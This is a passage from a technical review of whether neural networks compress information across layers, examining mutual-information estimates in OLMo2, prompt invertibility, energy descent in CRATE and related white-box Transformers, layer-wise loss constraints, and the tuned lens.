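Binning every neuron is impractical for a large language model. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a cheaper estimator. They rescale each token vector to length 1 and compute its cosine similarity to $m=100$ random directions. A softmax converts the similarities into weights that sum to one. Let $q_\ell$ be the average of these weights over all the token vectors in layer $\ell$, and $q_{\ell\mid x}$ the average over only the vectors with label $x$, for example all those where the current token is "bank". With $L$ layers, the estimate is

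$$I(X;Z)=\frac1{L\log m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[H(q_\ell)-\sum_xP(x)\,H(q_{\ell\mid x})\Big].$$

The formula gives a large value if vectors with the same label point in similar directions and vectors with different labels do not. With the next token as the label, it gives $I(Y;Z)$. Conklin and colleagues also used longer labels of up to four preceding or following tokens.

The estimator can miss information that the exact weights retain. With two equally common tokens and two directions, the estimate is 0.53 if the weights are $(0.9,0.1)$ for one token and $(0.1,0.9)$ for the other. If the weights move to $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, the estimate falls to 0.03. The exact weights still identify the token perfectly, because each token has its own pair. The softmax acts as the noise, and the estimate measures how distinguishable the tokens are under that noise.

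Conklin and colleagues applied this method to successive published pretraining checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of language models. In the model with 7 billion parameters, information about the following token rose first. As the training loss levelled off, information about the current token began to fall, while information about the following one stayed roughly constant. The 32-billion model followed a similar course. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the line $I(Y;Z)=I(X;Z)$, which they use as the bottleneck bound. The two-phase pattern in the 7-billion model also appeared on other texts and with 50 directions instead of 100.

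One proposed explanation is that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data before it can compress well. Other model families partly support this. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach the line. Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters did compress, after training on less than a tenth as much text as the small OLMo2. But Pythia with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training, and the proposed explanation there is too little training. If a small model's failure to compress can be attributed to its size and a large model's to too little training, almost any result from a single model fits the theory. Testing it would require varying model size and amount of data separately.

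The claim that models become "optimally compressed" is less secure than the claim that training has two phases. The true bottleneck curve for a vocabulary of this size was too hard to compute, and it may lie below the straight line. The line is also a strict limit only if a token's vector depends only on the label $X$, but attention brings in earlier tokens that a short label omits. Long labels can make the two estimates agree regardless of what the network has learned. If every three-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each label would pick out a single vector, and $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ would be equal even in an untrained network. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that four-token sequences are too rare for reliable estimates, but consider three-token sequences adequate. The results for single tokens don't have this problem because single tokens recur often.

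The estimate also doesn't measure how much information a vector contains in total. With 100 directions, it cannot exceed 6.6 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 15.6 bits. The highest value for a single token in any of the finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit. Because the estimate is an average over layers, it cannot show whether information falls from one layer to the next.

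Across 47 models, the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, but it did not predict how well models follow precise instructions. The comparison is between finished models, which differ in many other ways, so it does not show that compression improves performance.

### Different prompts, different vectors

If training made a model forget its input completely, some different prompts would have to produce the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens in models that read from left to right. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's final vector when the model has weights $\theta$, and consider

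$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

If the model is built from smooth functions such as GELU and the exponential, $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. $h$ is not zero everywhere, because some weights make the last token attend to the first place where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. A step of gradient descent does not map a region of positive volume in the space of weights into a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of steps.

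The proof assumes exact real numbers and excludes ReLU. It also gives no minimum distance between vectors, so two vectors could differ only in the thousandth decimal place. On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same vector, because there are more prompts than possible vectors. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that.

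In practice such collisions seem very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none that coincided. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. This minimum distance grew with depth, perhaps partly because the vectors themselves grow, as *Transformer Dynamics* reported for the same model.

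They also recovered prompts exactly, with an algorithm that uses the vectors at every position in one layer and works from left to right. Once it knows the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. This is much easier than recovering a whole prompt from its last vector, because the algorithm has to find only one new token at each position. The theorem implies that the last vector is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

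### What a decoder can recover

In practice, recovering a long text from its last vector is very hard. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from this vector. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and with Qwen3 0.6B, the second network restored about 5 per cent of the tokens in 512-token passages. In 16-token passages, it restored about 35 per cent.

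Comparisons with smaller Transformers show that pretraining did not cause most of this loss. The decoder recovered 4.7 per cent of the tokens from an untrained Transformer and 5.0 per cent from one trained to predict the next token. It recovered 33.5 per cent from a Transformer of the same kind trained to reproduce its input. A single vector can therefore hold much more of a text in usable form, but training to predict the next token does little to make a model store it there. The decoder was trained for only about a day on one high-end processor, so these figures are lower bounds.

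*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) also compares trained weights with random ones, but layer by layer and in convolutional image networks. It measures the share of the variance in a layer's input that a linear decoder can recover from the layer's output. In seven of the nine networks, this share was nearly 1.0 for the first layer with filters wider than one pixel, but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the last such layer.

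Layers discard input information mainly because of their shape. When the inputs vary in more directions than the layer has output channels, some information is lost, and this mismatch predicted the score better than depth did. The effect of training differed between networks, so trained layers did not consistently discard more than random ones. Spiridonov and colleagues then gave random layers one property of the trained layers at a time. Copying either how often each channel was active or how strongly the layer stretches different directions lowered recovery, while copying the directions themselves usually raised it. Training thus has opposing effects that partly cancel. These results do not transfer directly to Transformers, whose layers have outputs as wide as their inputs and add each update to the old vector.

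### Details that nobody asked about

A yes-or-no question is a severe test of the bottleneck because the answer needs only one bit. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the model's internal vectors and from its logits, the scores that the softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. For LLaVA-7B, the table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the object's colour and material and their average error on the number of other objects.

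| Information available | Colour | Material | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Internal vector, best layer | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 highest logits | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.78 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| About 500 logits | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The internal vectors retained details that were irrelevant to the answer, and many of these reached the output. The two highest logits, which mostly correspond to "yes" and "no", contained little of this information, but classifiers could identify most of the object's properties from a few dozen logits. Some of these properties appeared in the question, such as the colour and shape in a question about a blue sphere, but the classifiers could also predict properties that the question did not mention.

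This is strong evidence that the models keep some information irrelevant to the current question, but weaker evidence against a bottleneck with a broader target. A general-purpose model may have to answer a follow-up question about the same picture, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that it is unclear what the target should be for such a model. Until someone specifies the target, almost any retained detail could count as relevant.

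### Compression and expansion across layers

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, studied what happens between layers during in-context learning. Their tasks included turning a letter into a capital and naming the next letter of the alphabet. For each task they built 100 prompts, each with 15 examples, and recorded the vector of the last token at every layer. For two tasks with average vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ around them, they computed

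$$\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}.$$

The ratio is small when prompts for the same task have similar vectors and different tasks are far apart.

In several language models, the ratio fell over the early layers and rose over the later ones. The vector was most useful as a summary of the task where the ratio was lowest. When Jiang and colleagues inserted the vector from these layers into a run without examples, the model often still performed the task. In the later layers, the vector became less useful as a summary of the task but predicted the answer better. They conclude that the model first extracts the task and then applies it to the query.

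The pattern results from training, because the ratio was flat across the layers of a randomly initialised model and became U-shaped as training went on. Mamba, a language model without attention, showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on attention, and describing attention as clustering is not enough to explain it. The pattern also differs from a bottleneck that compresses steadily from input to output, and from any account in which one measure of compactness improves at every layer.

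However, the ratio does not measure information, because it can fall when the tasks move apart even if everything else about the prompts remains in the vector. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025) estimated mutual information in *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* and found a partly similar trend. They reported that hidden states lost information about the first layer between layers 12 and 28 and gained information about the emotion expressed in a text. But they first projected the states onto directions associated with emotions, so their estimate would miss information stored in other directions.

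### Information at different precisions

Most of these results are compatible because the methods measure the vectors at different levels of precision. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first, $+10$ or $-10$, encodes the task, and the second, $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, encodes an object's colour. The four combinations give four different vectors, so the exact mutual information is 2 bits, as we would expect from the injectivity theorem. A linear classifier can recover the colour by multiplying the second entry by 100.

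The colour accounts for only a millionth of the variance, so it barely affects measures that depend on distances or directions. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the second entry carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Jiang and colleagues' ratio would be almost zero, as if each task had a single vector, and Conklin and colleagues' directions would hardly change with the colour. Differences far below the permitted error $\varepsilon$ likewise have a negligible effect on the coding rate. Training could therefore reduce the space a detail takes up without erasing it. Badger's results also indicate that a vector may identify a text uniquely and yet be too hard to decode in practice.

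How much information a model discards thus depends on the smallest difference that counts. One way to set this limit is to measure how much noise the network tolerates. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by training small image networks with different amounts of noise in the hidden layers. A network without noise made an average of 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 for noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 2,200 for 0.5. Differences well below 0.1 were therefore unnecessary for the task, even if they identified the input exactly. Conklin and colleagues instead set the softness of their weights from the length of the vectors and the number of directions, so their estimates do not show whether the details a language model appears to discard still affect its predictions.

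## Whether trained networks lower the stated objective

Energies and coding rates are easier to measure than mutual information because one can compute them from a single input's tokens and a layer's weights. Several groups have tracked them across layers. Their results seem to disagree, mostly because the groups measured different terms of the objective at different points in the layer.

### The pairwise energy in sentiment classifiers

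Yang and colleagues tested their energy function on IMDb and SST-2, two collections of film reviews used for classifying opinions as positive or negative. The network had 12 layers with symmetric weights. They computed the energy after each layer for 200 random test examples, once with random weights and once after 2,000 training steps. The average energy fell steadily across the layers in both cases.

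This is good evidence that the conditions for descent, which are hard to check directly, roughly hold in a network of this kind. The energy also never reached the region near the minimum where the theory allows it to go up and down. But the energy already fell with random weights, so the fall comes from the form of the layer, and training only preserved it.

The two sets of curves show slightly different functions. For the trained network, Yang and colleagues used the version of the energy that keeps each token near its starting vector. That version also changes the layer's design by adding a connection back to the input, so the energy was not simply fitted to the run afterwards. But they show no curve for the original energy in a trained network.

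### Compression and sparsity in CRATE

Yu and colleagues measured CRATE's subspace coding rate $R^c$ at the output of each attention block, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images on which they counted non-zero entries. In the trained CRATE-Small, both $R^c$ and the share of non-zero entries usually fell from one layer to the next. The Tiny, Base and Large models behaved similarly, and models with more layers tended to lower both quantities more effectively. An untrained network did not lower them effectively, but it improved with training. The fall in $R^c$ is therefore learned, unlike the fall in Yang and colleagues' energy.

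However, the curves do not show that each attention block lowers its own coding rate. They plot $R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2};U^\ell)$, the rate after block $\ell$ measured with that block's subspaces. The next point uses the next block's tokens and subspaces, so the value can fall even if no token moves. For example, if two tokens both equal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, changing the subspaces from the coordinate axes in one layer to the diagonals in the next lowers $R^c$ from 0.405 to 0.347 with the tokens unchanged.

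The size of the weights also affects $R^c$. Yu and colleagues rescaled the columns of the learned $U_k$ before plotting the inner products between them, which suggests that the columns do not all have length 1. Halving the length of the diagonal basis vectors in the example would lower $R^c$ further, from 0.347 to 0.112. Isolating the effect of a block therefore requires measuring $R^c$ before and after it with the same bases. Hu and colleagues did this in their attention-only test with random bases, and the rate rose at every layer. The CRATE curves, however, contain only the values after each block.

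The measurements also leave out the expansion term $R$, which is supposed to stop the tokens from collapsing. Merging tokens lowers $R^c$ but can also lower the rate reduction $R-R^c$, and this could be happening in CRATE. Yu and colleagues' pictures of the token matrix show it becoming closer to low-rank with depth, and tokens that occupy fewer directions usually have a smaller $R$. The measurements support the claim that a trained CRATE gradually compresses and sparsifies its tokens, but do not establish that it improves sparse rate reduction as a whole.

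### The same measurements in an ordinary ViT

As a control, Yu and colleagues repeated the measurements on pretrained vision Transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Base, and found that these networks do not optimise the objective. So not every stack of Transformer layers produces the falling curves. However, the comparison has two weaknesses.

Computing $R^c$ requires a single basis for each head, but an ordinary head has separate query, key and value matrices. Yu and colleagues do not specify which of these they used. Hu and colleagues do not consider the objective properly defined for such heads, so they limited their study to CRATE and its variants.

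The sparsity measurement is not quite fair to the ViT either. Any zeros in the ViT would be in the hidden layer of the feed-forward block, but Yu and colleagues measured the block's output. They also counted entries with absolute values below 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which allows for small values that are not exactly zero, but these counts depend on the scale of the tokens. If the entries are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 38 per cent of them are below 0.5 in absolute value. If every entry doubles, the share drops to about 20 per cent, although their relative sizes are unchanged.

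A ViT classifies ImageNet images more accurately than a CRATE of the same configuration, regardless of how these particular quantities should be measured in a ViT. A network evidently does not need to lower them to classify well.

### The full objective on smaller images

Hu and colleagues measured all three terms together. They trained CRATE and its variants CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each network had 12 layers, tokens of width 384 and six heads. At every layer, and at several stages of training, they computed

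$$0.1\,\|Z\|_0+R^c(Z)-R(Z),$$

which is sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, so lower values are better. The table sets their findings beside the earlier ones.

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Quantity | $R^c$ and sparsity, separately | all three terms, added together |
| Untrained network | no effective fall | falls over about 9 layers, then rises |
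| Effect of training | stronger fall across layers | higher value at almost every layer |

The two entries in the last row are consistent, because training can raise the objective at every layer and still make it fall more steeply with depth. Suppose the objective is 10, 9 and 8 at three successive layers of an untrained network, and 20, 15 and 11 after training. The value is higher at every layer, but it now falls by 9 from the first layer to the last instead of by 2.

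The disagreement about untrained networks is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the relative sizes of the terms. As printed, Hu and colleagues' formula adds 0.1 for every non-zero entry. For 196 random tokens of width 384, the size they used in their attention-only test, $R^c-R$ is about 250, while the penalty is about 3,760 if half of the entries are zero. Unless they rescaled the count, their curves mostly track sparsity, and a substantial change in the coding rates could be hard to see. The studies also differ in their data, starting weights and point of measurement. Plotting each term separately before and after each block, with the bases held fixed, would do much to resolve the disagreement.

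All four variants showed the early fall at initialisation, including CRATE-C, which adds the attention output, and CRATE-N, which subtracts it. So the fall can't depend on attention taking a step in the right direction. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparse-coding block also compresses the tokens, and a small example shows that it can. With the coordinate axes as subspaces and $\varepsilon=1$, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have an $R^c$ of 0.347. The ReLU turns the second token into zero, and $R^c$ drops to 0.203.

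Hu and colleagues propose that a random network compresses too much and discards useful information, which the learned weights then restore. This explanation for the effect of training is plausible, but they did not test it. The curves do show that training on labels moves these networks towards worse values of the objective that their layers were built to improve. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe sparse rate reduction as an energy function that the forward pass optimises, although the paper supports that description best for untrained networks.

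### Does a lower value go with better generalisation?

A network may lower an objective without benefiting from it, so Hu and colleagues tested whether networks with lower values also do better on new images. They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout (randomly zeroing entries during training) and which of the four variants they used. They trained each model without data augmentation until its training loss reached 0.01. They then averaged the objective over the layers and compared it with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss. Since all the models stopped at about the same training loss, ranking them by this gap is in effect ranking them by validation loss.

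They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table includes two competing predictors, margin and flatness. Margin is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and flatness reflects how much random noise can be added to the weights before the loss rises.

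| Predictor of the gap | Width 384 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rate reduction | 0.445 | 0.407 |
| Inverse margin | 0.415 | 0.173 |
| Flatness | 0.333 | 0.337 |

A coefficient of 0.445 means that the objective ranks about 72 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the inverse margin. That lead is too small to mean much, because there are only about 32 models at each width, and chance alone would produce coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for that many unrelated models. The positive correlation is more convincing, since it appears at both widths.

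Much of the correlation comes from differences between the four variants. At width 384, the coefficient is 0.714 when only the variant changes and $-0.067$ when only the batch size changes. Hu and colleagues also report an average over these one-at-a-time comparisons. The objective has the highest average at width 384, but at width 768 flatness scores 0.409 and the objective 0.313.

They treat a high correlation coefficient as a sign of causation, which correlation cannot establish. Adding the objective to the training loss is a better test because it changes the objective directly. To reduce computation, they applied the penalty only to the last layer and blocked its gradient from reaching earlier layers. The table gives the accuracy without the penalty, in per cent, and the gain from adding it, in percentage points.

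| Network | CIFAR-10 | Gain | CIFAR-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.87 | +0.74 | 43.40 | +1.13 |
| CRATE-N | 81.52 | +0.39 | 55.11 | +0.51 |
| CRATE-T | 85.49 | +0.03 | 60.59 | +0.10 |
| CRATE | 86.67 | +0.12 | 62.40 | +0.12 |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but for the two best networks the gain was never more than 0.12 points, or 12 images in a test set of 10,000. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs. The choice of layer matters more than the penalty's average benefit. On CIFAR-10, penalising the second layer raised the accuracy of all four networks by 0.35 to 0.89 points, while penalising a layer chosen at random during training lowered it by 1.2 to 1.9 points. If lowering the objective helped the network in general, the effect would probably not depend so much on the layer where it is lowered.

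Accuracy also does not consistently improve when a variant follows the objective more faithfully. CRATE-N, which Hu and colleagues regard as more faithful than CRATE-C, beats it by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10, as expected. But CRATE-T, which has no derivation, beats CRATE-N by 4 points with the same number of parameters. Replacing the output matrix with the identity still gives 83.18 per cent accuracy. The original CRATE is the most accurate, though its free output matrix raises the number of parameters from 3.94 to 5.71 million.

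Hu and colleagues list CRATE-N's weaker performance among the limitations of their work, along with the study's small scale and its restriction to classification and to the CRATE family. In their slides, they conclude that the objective is a possible basis for design but "not necessarily principled", and that a more faithful network need not be better.

### Training every layer to lower the loss

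If training does not preserve descent by itself, one can require it. Ordinary training evaluates the loss only after the last layer, so an intermediate layer may raise it freely provided that later layers make up for the damage. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attach the same readout, a linear map followed by a softmax, to every layer of a text classifier. Let $F_\ell$ be the average loss of the predictions read from layer $\ell$. They minimise the final loss $F_L$ subject to

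$$F_\ell\le(1-\alpha)\,F_{\ell-1}\qquad\text{for every layer }\ell,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction by which each layer has to reduce the loss.

Their method gives each constraint a multiplier $\mu_\ell\ge0$ and works with the function

$$F_L+\sum_{\ell}\mu_\ell\,\big[F_\ell-(1-\alpha)F_{\ell-1}\big].$$

A primal step changes the weights to lower this function, and a dual step then changes the multipliers to raise it. Suppose the loss is 0.50 after one layer and 0.48 after the next. With $\alpha=0.2$ the limit is 0.40, so the constraint is violated by 0.08 and its multiplier grows in proportion to that violation. The next primal step gives more priority to reducing the violation. Once a layer's loss is below its limit, its multiplier shrinks towards zero.

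A network could easily satisfy all these constraints by starting from a very poor prediction, so Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also limit the loss after the first layer. In practice they allow some slack in the constraints, because there may be no network that meets all of them.

The method relies on a 2023 theorem by Chamon and colleagues, which guarantees that each constraint holds approximately with high probability. The guarantee that all the constraints hold together weakens as their number grows. If each of 24 constraints holds with probability 0.95 and failures are independent, they all hold with probability 0.29. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues use the theorem to prove that the best loss reached so far comes close to the optimum as the number of layers grows. Their proof assumes that a network meeting the constraints exists and that layers of this form can approximate any function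 well.

The constraints also apply to averages over the data. In a RoBERTa trained on film reviews with $\alpha=0.2$, the loss on individual reviews fell on 70.8 per cent of the steps from one layer to the next. The loss on a typical review therefore rose at about seven of the 24 layers, even though the average loss fell steadily.

The main benefit was robustness to noise in the token vectors. In RoBERTa, requiring a reduction of half at every layer raised accuracy from 65 per cent to over 75 per cent under heavy noise, which had 1.65 times the standard deviation of the clean vectors. Accuracy without unusual noise fell by less than 0.3 points. The gains were smaller on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.1 8B was also fine-tuned to follow instructions, with and without a constraint. A GPT-5 judge chose the constrained and unconstrained models equally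 often when inputs were clean. With strong noise, it chose the constrained model in 70 per cent of comparisons, after a correction for length.

Results on video were more mixed. Three networks were trained to remove noise from surveillance footage: a ViT, Yang and colleagues' energy-based Transformer, and DUST, a Transformer that combines the same attention energy with sparse coding. Across three datasets and various depths and levels of training noise, the constrained network had the lower average error in 74 of 105 settings. In one setting, constraints cut the error of a five-layer DUST from 28.3 to 14.7. But some constrained runs failed badly. A seven-layer DUST reached an error of 138.4 with constraints, against 13.5 without them, because the alternating method had not converged. Yang and colleagues' seven-layer network did better with constraints in only 5 of 15 settings, so extra depth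 did not reliably help.

The task loss is the quantity that falls in these experiments, which limits what they can show about energies. The loss depends on the correct answer, which the network does not have when it processes an input, so no layer can be following its gradient directly. The constraint makes the answer easier to read from each successive layer, but it does not make the layers descend the energy from which a network was derived. In an appendix, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues assume that a network derived from an energy lowers it "by construction", although they begin the paper by noting that learned weights may violate the conditions for this. Yang and colleagues' energy curves are compatible with the uneven loss curves of unconstrained networks, because an energy can fall at every layer while the loss goes up and down.

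### Refinement in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models are trained without descent constraints, but their intermediate layers often contain an early version of the final prediction. The simplest way to see this is the logit lens, which applies the model's output map to a token vector from an intermediate layer, as though the network had stopped there. The method does not work for every model, and in one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

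*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) blames the method for much of this failure and adds a learned correction for each layer. If $h_\ell$ is the token vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the model's output matrix, the tuned lens predicts

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The resulting predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens. The features that most influenced these predictions also influenced the model's own output, which suggests that the lens recovers information the model uses. The paper interprets each layer as making a small update to a prediction of the next token, a view known as iterative inference.

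This view relies on the residual path, which carries the guess from layer to layer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) points out that the view suits models that normalise each block's input, as most recent ones do. It is unclear whether it also suits older designs that normalise after each block.

Iterative inference resembles descent on the distance between $p_\ell$ and the final prediction, but some fall is inevitable because that distance is zero at the end by definition. A random walk also approaches its own endpoint. If it takes $L$ independent steps with mean zero and mean squared length 1, its mean squared distance from the endpoint after $\ell$ steps is $L-\ell$, the same uninformative objective that one can construct for any network after a run. Perplexity on the actual next token is a better measure because the text fixes the target independently of the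 model.

Another problem is that the learned correction is trained to match the final output, so it may find an answer that can be predicted from the layer's vector before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps in this way and cites evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does.

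Interventions show more clearly how layers depend on one another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of the layers in pretrained language models does not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. This fits poorly with an algorithm in which each step starts from the result of the previous steps, but it does not rule out very short steps. For gradient descent on $\tfrac12z^2$ with a step size of 0.01, leaving out one step changes the next step by only 1 per cent. If the steps were that short, the layers would mostly add separate contributions, and the shape of the objective would have little influence on the result.

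The same paper finds that models do not use more of their depth on more complex inputs, whereas an iterative solver usually needs more steps for a harder problem. Its comparison of shallow and deep models fits the optimisation view better. When the researchers learned linear maps from the layers of one model to those of another, layers at the same relative depth matched best. A deeper model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, much as an algorithm with a smaller step size takes more steps along the same path.

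These steps are probably far from equal. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 variants of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, by skipping layers and reading predictions from intermediate ones. It found that a subset of the layers often does most of the computation that matters for later tasks, while the rest mainly make small refinements. The pattern held for models that predict the next element, fill in missing ones or use diffusion, so it does not seem to depend on one training method.

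## How networks built from an objective perform

In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues argue that deriving networks from compression can make them significantly simpler and more efficient. CRATE is the main test of this claim. It has less than a third of the parameters of an ordinary Transformer with the same width and depth, because its weights are tied and its sparse-coding block is small. Yu and colleagues wanted only to show that a basic version of the design works on real data, not that it beats heavily engineered Transformers.

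### CRATE and ViT at equal size

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, for networks trained on that dataset alone.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |

With about the same number of parameters, CRATE is 4.8 points less accurate than ViT at the smaller size and 1.6 points less accurate at the larger. Yu and colleagues call the two architectures similar, which is fair for the larger pair. After further training on four smaller datasets, CRATE-Base was within half a point of ViT-Small on three of them and 3.3 points behind on Oxford Pets. CRATE-Large has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base but is only half a point more accurate, and it is still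 slightly less accurate than ViT-Tiny.

CRATE-Base and ViT-Small are equal in size, but CRATE-Base's token vectors are twice as long, so its matrix multiplications take about a third more computation per token. The ViT baseline is also weak. In Zhou and colleagues' robustness experiments, a ViT-Small with a different training recipe reached 79.9 per cent on ImageNet. CRATE might gain as much from a better recipe, but this comparison doesn't test that.

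### Accuracy and departures from the derivation

CRATE's attention block departs from its derivation by using a freely learned output matrix $W$. Hu and colleagues compared CRATE on CIFAR-10 with CRATE-C, which keeps the derived matrix, and CRATE-T, which replaces it without adding parameters. CRATE-T recovered most of CRATE's lead over CRATE-C, so most of the improvement came from dropping the derived matrix and little from learning $W$ freely.

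The sparse-coding block shows the same pattern. Yang and colleagues, who developed CRATE-α, started from a CRATE-Base with 32-pixel patches. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K and training on the much smaller ImageNet-1K, it scored 68.5 per cent. Their three changes to the derived block raised the score to 76.5 per cent.

Some of this gain must come from size. The larger dictionary adds about 21 million parameters and the separate output dictionary about 28 million, which more than triples the size of the network. Only the residual connection, which brought the smallest gain, adds no parameters. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the original CRATE gained so little from a similar increase, though with less training data. On text, too, a CRATE-α with 57 million parameters had a lower loss than a CRATE with 60 million, 3.28 against 3.37, after 80 per cent as many training steps.

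### Larger models and their cost

CRATE-α improves with size when pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With 8-pixel patches, the Large model (254 million parameters) reached 85.1 per cent and the Base model 83.2. The fairest comparison with an ordinary Transformer is between a CRATE-α-Large and a ViT-Large that use nearly the same computation per image (210 and 191 billion operations). CRATE-α scored 84.6 per cent and ViT 85.2, and both processed about 35.5 images per second.

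This match depended on the choice of image size. When both networks receive images of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel patches, CRATE-α-Base needs 47 per cent more computation than ViT-Base and processes 233 images per second, compared with 375. Yang and colleagues describe the difference as slight. The difference comes from the second ISTA step, which makes each block multiply each token by four large matrices instead of the two in an ordinary block. CRATE-α-Base still has fewer parameters than ViT-Base, 72 million compared with 87 million.

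Patch size affects accuracy more than any of the three changes. CRATE-α-Base rises from 76.5 to 81.2 and then 83.2 per cent as the patches shrink from 32 to 16 to 8 pixels. Each halving produces four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many attention scores. Linear attention, as in the Token Statistics Transformer, would help most here because its computation grows only fourfold. Yang and colleagues instead saved computation by pretraining with 32-pixel patches and switching to 8-pixel patches for the final training. This cut the total computation for the Large model by 84 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 85.1 to 84.2 per cent.

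The largest network in the CRATE family is CRATE-α-Huge, with 527 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to match photographs with their captions, then had it classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labels. It scored 72.3 per cent, 2.5 points more than the Large model, which scored 9.0 points more than the Base model. An ordinary ViT of the same nominal size scored higher, though its training settings were somewhat different. Other researchers have scaled ordinary ViTs to 22 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as CRATE-α-Huge has.

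### Language models

The gap is wider in language. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a validation loss of 2.85, compared with 3.37 for a CRATE half that size and 3.14 for a CRATE-α with 120 million. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 17, 29 and 23. Only CRATE-α is about the same size as GPT-2, and it had completed 55 per cent of its planned training steps, so the final gap may be smaller. Yu and colleagues also trained a CRATE version of BERT and count it among the architecture's successes. Xu and colleagues' energy-based networks came closer to matching an ordinary language model.

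### A loss that matches the layers

CRATE's designers derive its layers from sparse rate reduction but train its weights to predict labels, hidden patches or words. Hu and colleagues found that training on labels made the sparse rate reduction objective worse. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to remove this mismatch between the layers' objective and the training loss. It puts the expansion term $R$ into the training loss and leaves only compression and sparsity to the layers.

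LeJEPA trains image networks without labels. It cuts several crops from each image and trains the network to give them similar vectors, called embeddings. A network could do this by giving every image the same embedding, so another term pushes the embeddings of a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Bai and colleagues prove that if the total variance is fixed, $R$ is highest when the variance is equal in every direction, and that the part of LeJEPA's term that depends on covariance is lowest at the same point.

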